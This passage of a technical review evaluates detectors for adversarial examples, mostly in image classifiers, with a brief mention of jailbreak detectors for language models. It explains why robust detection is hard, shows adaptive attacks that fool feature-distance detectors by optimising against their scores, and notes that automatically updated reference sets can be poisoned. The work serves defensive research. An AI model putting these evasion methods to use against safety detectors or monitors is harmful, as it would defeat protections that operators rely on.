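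However, all four harmless collections consist of ordinary questions and instructions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) points to a harder case, prompts that have a harmless purpose but contain words associated with danger, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. According to the paper, most earlier detectors are built on the assumption that harmless and malicious prompts separate cleanly under the right distance measure.

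### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these neighbour-based studies appears to have tested an adaptive attacker. Yung and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the words of adversarial prompts, and CurvaLID still reached 98.4% accuracy, but the reordering was not optimised against the detector's score and may have stopped some prompts from working. Liu and colleagues noted that LID had failed against stronger attacks on images and left the question of whether it also fails on text to future work.

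*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) observed that earlier detectors for text had considered only attackers who did not know about them. It also tested a stricter setting on news articles, in which the attacker had access to the detector. FGWS, the rare-word method, performed poorly in this setting.

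## General limits: error rates, cost and the difficulty of robust detection

Each attack described so far defeated one detector or a few, so a better design might still succeed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that withstands every change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The classifier is far too slow to use, but researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are, so the result lets them check whether a detector's scores are plausible.

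### Turning a detector into a classifier

Here a defence means a network together with its detector, which either rejects an input or labels it. Tramèr counts the defence as robust on an image x if it labels the unaltered x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either rejects that image or gives it the correct label of x. The classifier built from this defence handles an input in two steps:

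1. It runs the defence. If the defence accepts the input, the classifier returns the defence's label.
2. If the defence rejects the input, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the defence accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose a defence is robust on a photograph of a cat at ε = 8/255, and an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4/255. If the defence accepts the altered photograph, it must label it "cat", because the change is within 8/255. If the defence rejects it, the search looks for an accepted image within 4/255 of the altered photograph. It will find one, because the original is within that distance and the defence accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original, so the defence must label that image "cat" too. A defence that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 therefore gives a classifier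 that is robust on at least 90% of images at 4/255.

The same relation holds for error-correcting codes. A code that sends every bit three times, as 000 or 111, can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The proof requires only a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it also covers text attacks that replace a limited number of words. It does not cover jailbreaks that have no harmless original prompt.

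Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects every input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. It is also too slow to run exactly, and it rejects or mislabels clean images wherever the classifier is not robust. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. It would give a detector with a robust accuracy of 79% at 8/255 that rejects or mislabels up to 21% of clean images.

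### What near-perfect detection would imply

The classifier implied by a good detector would take too much computation to run, but Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarially trained networks can already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly, yet they do much worse on new images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. Building the classifier from the detector requires no more training data than the detector did. This argument rests on experience, and a future method might prove it wrong, but until then a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves as much suspicion as the classifier would.

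Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The check calculates a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the network's ordinary error rate from 100%. For JTLA on CIFAR-10 these were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a lower bound of 56%. The table shows the detectors that measure neighbours, density or distance to a class.

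| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

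In 12 of the 14 cases, the detector implied a better classifier than any that existed. JTLA on MNIST is the clearest example. A change of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed that much change could replace one digit with another. No detector can catch this, so JTLA's good result must come from an attack that failed to find such images.

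The comparison is less fair to LID. Ma and colleagues measured detection of particular attacks and made only limited claims about robustness, whereas Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance. Lorenz and colleagues made no general claim for multiLID either. But anyone who took its perfect scores at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as a sign of robustness would also have to accept that there is a classifier as accurate at 4/255 as the network is on clean images.

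For defences with a mathematical guarantee, the results closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255. With both perturbation limits doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. All of these are far below the accuracies that most detector papers report.

### A battery of feature-distance detectors

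The theorem doesn't give an attacker a way to find the images that a detector misses. For detectors that measure distance in a hidden layer, adding that distance to the attack's objective is often enough. Ali Borji tested this in 2026 in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, with an unusual attack that makes a large change to an image but keeps the network's label the same, whereas most attacks make a small change that alters the label. The attack repeatedly lowers the network's error on the correct class and pushes the image away whenever it comes within a set distance of the original. At an L2 distance of about 12, the CIFAR-10 images look like coloured noise. In a small trial, five people recognised 9% of such images, while the network still gave the original label with almost full confidence.

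A Mahalanobis detector on the embedding of a ResNet-18 flagged all of these images at a 5% false positive rate. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective with a weight of 0.001. The detector flagged none of the new images, and the network's labels and the size of the change stayed the same. A second detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none of them, so the attacker did not need the defender's exact parameters.

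The battery included the same test with four detectors, each with its threshold set on clean images not used to fit the detector. Two were Mahalanobis detectors that used the embedding, one with a covariance matrix shared by all classes and the other with a matrix per class. The third used an earlier layer, and the fourth measured the cosine distance to the nearest neighbours. The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged.

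| Images | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | Mahalanobis, per class | Mahalanobis, earlier layer | Nearest neighbours, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Attacked, detector ignored | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Attacked, aimed at the first detector | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Attacked, aimed at both layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borji concluded that none of the feature-distance detectors tested resisted an adaptive attacker who could differentiate them. The nearest-neighbour score missed every adversarial image even before the attacker adapted, because the images' representations still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well a neighbour search resists an adaptive attacker. The experiment also doesn't cover the Euclidean distances that LID and LNG use, label counts, or several layers of neighbours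 at once.

The attack is also easier than an ordinary one because the network already gives the label that the attacker wants, and because the attacker has far more room to satisfy the detector. A budget of 8/255 on every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, about a seventh of the change here. The method of adding the detector's distance to the objective carries over to ordinary attacks. Doing so had no drawback for the attacker in this experiment, but that gives little evidence about the drawback for an attacker who must change the label within 8/255.

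The battery's most useful finding for other detectors may be that setting a threshold on the images used to fit a detector can give misleading results. When Borji did this with the per-class detector, it seemed to resist the adaptive attack completely, flagging 100% of the images, but its false positive rate on new clean images was 77%. A neighbour detector can easily have the same problem, because an image in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. If a defender sets the threshold on those images without excluding each one from its own neighbours, the threshold will be far too strict for new images.

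### Detectors compared under one protocol

Papers that introduce detectors use different networks, attacks and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* tested eight detectors on the same networks against the same attacks, which did not take the detector into account. LID was the only neighbour method. The table gives its detection rate, averaged over 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset. NIC, the strongest detector overall, learns each layer's normal activation patterns and how one layer's pattern leads to the next. The last column is for attacks made on a surrogate network.

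| Dataset | LID, detected | LID, false positives | LID's rank | NIC, detected | NIC, false positives | LID, surrogate attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.1% | 1.2% | 6th of 8 | 99.8% | 10.1% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 10.0% | 2nd of 8 | 78.7% | 10.1% | 30.4% |
| SVHN | 58.5% | 10.8% | 2nd of 8 | 85.7% | 10.0% | 46.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.9% | 8.1% | 2nd of 7 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.2% |

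These ranks are rough because the detectors ran at different false positive rates. On MNIST, three of the five detectors that beat LID, including NIC, had more false positives. The averages also hide complete failures. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the trained LID detector flagged no images, clean or adversarial, for 5 of the 17 attack settings.

A newer comparison, in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024), also includes JTLA. The paper introduces a detector that repeatedly blanks out and repaints parts of an image and measures how much the image and the network's output change. It tests this detector against seven others, using six attacks on two networks. On CIFAR-10 the new detector came first, as one would expect, with an average AUC of 97.8%. Averaging the paper's results for four of the others gives 92.2% for kernel density with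 dropout, 91.1% for the Mahalanobis detector, 88.6% for LID and 80.7% for JTLA. LID was fifth of eight and JTLA sixth. On CIFAR-100 they were fifth and sixth of seven, while on MNIST JTLA came third, with 95.8%.

JTLA's average again combines very different results on different attacks. On the CIFAR-10 VGG19 it reached 96.7% against Square, but only 57.3% against PGD and 58.5% against AutoAttack. When the developers trained every detector on FGSM and tested it on the other five attacks, LID averaged 78.9% and JTLA 72.8%. Both beat the Mahalanobis detector (59.3%) and kernel density (53.5%), whose AUC against PGD was only 2.7%, far worse than guessing. The best results in this test came from methods that measure how the network's output changes when the image does, not where the image's representation lies.

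These averages assume that the attacker uses only one attack. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) attacked each image in several ways and counted a success only if the detector caught every version that fooled the network. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the images from each of four attacks. If it misses the same images each time, it still scores 90%. If it never misses the same image twice, it scores 60%, and an attacker who can try all four attacks evades it on 40% of images. In the paper's evaluation, which included LID and kernel density, detectors that did well against one known attack could do poorly by this measure. Detectors trained on adversarial examples did about as well as those trained only on clean data, so the advantage of knowing the attack largely disappeared.

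### What a false positive rate means in use

In most of these experiments, about half of the test images are adversarial. In use, nearly all inputs are likely to be clean, so a larger share of alarms will be false. Suppose a system handles a million inputs and one in 1,000 is adversarial. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 5% will flag 900 adversarial inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 900 of its 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, will be correct.

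The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, including some that *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* measured for LID on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Invented | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Invented | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
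| LID, BIM at 16/255 | 98.55% | 0.44% | 986 | 4,396 | 18% |
| LID, average of all attacks | 67.06% | 9.99% | 671 | 99,800 | 0.7% |
| LID, high-confidence CW at 8/255 | 44.59% | 15.01% | 446 | 149,950 | 0.3% |

Even at the 1% false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner asked for, more than nine in ten alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. DkNN with a credibility threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about 10% of clean inputs. At that rate, only about 1% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every attack.

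Whether a false positive rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A rate of 1% may be tolerable if the system merely asks the user to take another photograph, but probably isn't if a person has to investigate each alarm. The share of inputs that are attacks also varies, and an attacker can raise it by trying again. An attacker who gets past the detector 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent tries.

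A high AUC can hide all of this, because it averages the detection rate over every possible false positive rate, from 0% to 100%. The range below 1%, where a usable detector has to work, makes up one hundredth of the average. Consider two invented detectors:

- The first gives 90% of adversarial inputs a higher score than any clean input, and scores the remaining 10% like random clean inputs.
- The second gives every adversarial input a higher score than 95% of clean inputs, but a lower score than the other 5%.

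Two detectors can both have an AUC of 95% even if, at a false positive rate of 1%, one catches 90% of attacks and the other catches none. Even a detector with an AUC of 99% can catch no attacks at that rate. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 99% catches about 83% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 58% at 0.1%.

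A trained detector's output also depends on the proportion of attacks in its training data. Cohen and colleagues trained NNIF's logistic regression on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so its probabilities apply when half of all inputs are attacks. In that mixture, an output of 90% means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. When one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the odds fall to 9 to 999, and the true probability is about 0.9%. The output would have to exceed 99.9% before an attack became more likely than not.

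Very low false positive rates are also hard to guarantee or measure. DkNN's calibration set for MNIST had 750 images. If the defender rejects only inputs that disagree with their neighbours more than all 750 did, the false positive rate is guaranteed only to be at most 1/751, or about 0.13%. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes at least 999 calibration images. Measuring a rate that low reliably takes many more clean images, since 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms.

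The reporting of error rates is improving only slowly. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which introduces a detector trained for adaptive attacks, gives the AUC, the detection rate at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, and the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts. A month earlier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far still used AUC as their main measure, along with accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

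### Storage, search and adversarial examples

The detectors differ in what they require of the defender. NNIF is by far the slowest because, for every new input, it also has to score the influence of the training examples.

| Detector | What the defender keeps | Search for each input | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Training images' representations at every layer, and calibration scores | One per layer | None |
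| JTLA | Compressed representations of clean images at several layers | One per layer | None |
| LID and multiLID | Clean images, or their representations | Distances to 100 images at each layer | For training |
| NNIF | Training images and their representations | Distances to the training set, at one layer or all | For training |
| LNG | Embeddings of clean and adversarial images | Two hops, at the embedding only | For training and as references |

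Storage depends mostly on which layers the detector uses. An embedding of 512 numbers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 0.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. An early layer with 65,536 numbers per image takes about 13 gigabytes. Compressing that layer to 330 numbers per image, as JTLA does, reduces this to less than 0.07 gigabytes.

An exact search compares the input with every stored representation, so the computation grows in proportion to both the number of references and their length. Modern hardware is often fast enough for this. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used the distance to the kth nearest neighbour to recognise unfamiliar images, with the whole ImageNet training set as references. That is about 1.3 million embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Classifying and checking an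 image took 10.31 milliseconds, compared with 7.04 for a score that uses only the network's output.

Using a random 1% of those references cut the time to 7.04 milliseconds and hardly changed the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted, which went from 54.7% to 54.3%. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which runs many more searches because it looks for neighbours of every region of an image, also found that a sample works well if it contains enough references. Both results concern naturally unfamiliar images, and neither study tested whether a smaller reference set makes a detector easier to attack.

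Either k or the distance threshold has to change when the size of the reference set does. In a region of dimension m, the distance to the kth neighbour is proportional to (k/n)^(1/m), where n is the number of references. With m = 20, ten times as many references bring the kth neighbour about 11% closer, so the old threshold would let more adversarial inputs through. When Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of their references, they lowered k from 1,000 to 10, which left k/n unchanged.

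The stored representations also go out of date when the classifier is retrained. Engineers then have to run all the reference images through the new network and reset the thresholds. This is nearly all the work for DkNN and JTLA, but for LID, NNIF and LNG they also have to attack the new network, since the old adversarial examples may not fool it, and train the detector again. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* describes this training as time-consuming for LID, although checking an input afterwards is quick.

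Even if the network stays the same, a new camera or a new type of product can put clean images far from all the references and cause more false alarms. DkNN's guarantee does not cover images from a new source. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 5% cuts the share of alarms that are real from 8.3% to 1.8%. The defender can add recent images to the reference set without retraining the network, but has to check them first. If the system added every accepted input automatically, an attacker could plant examples that make later attacks look normal.
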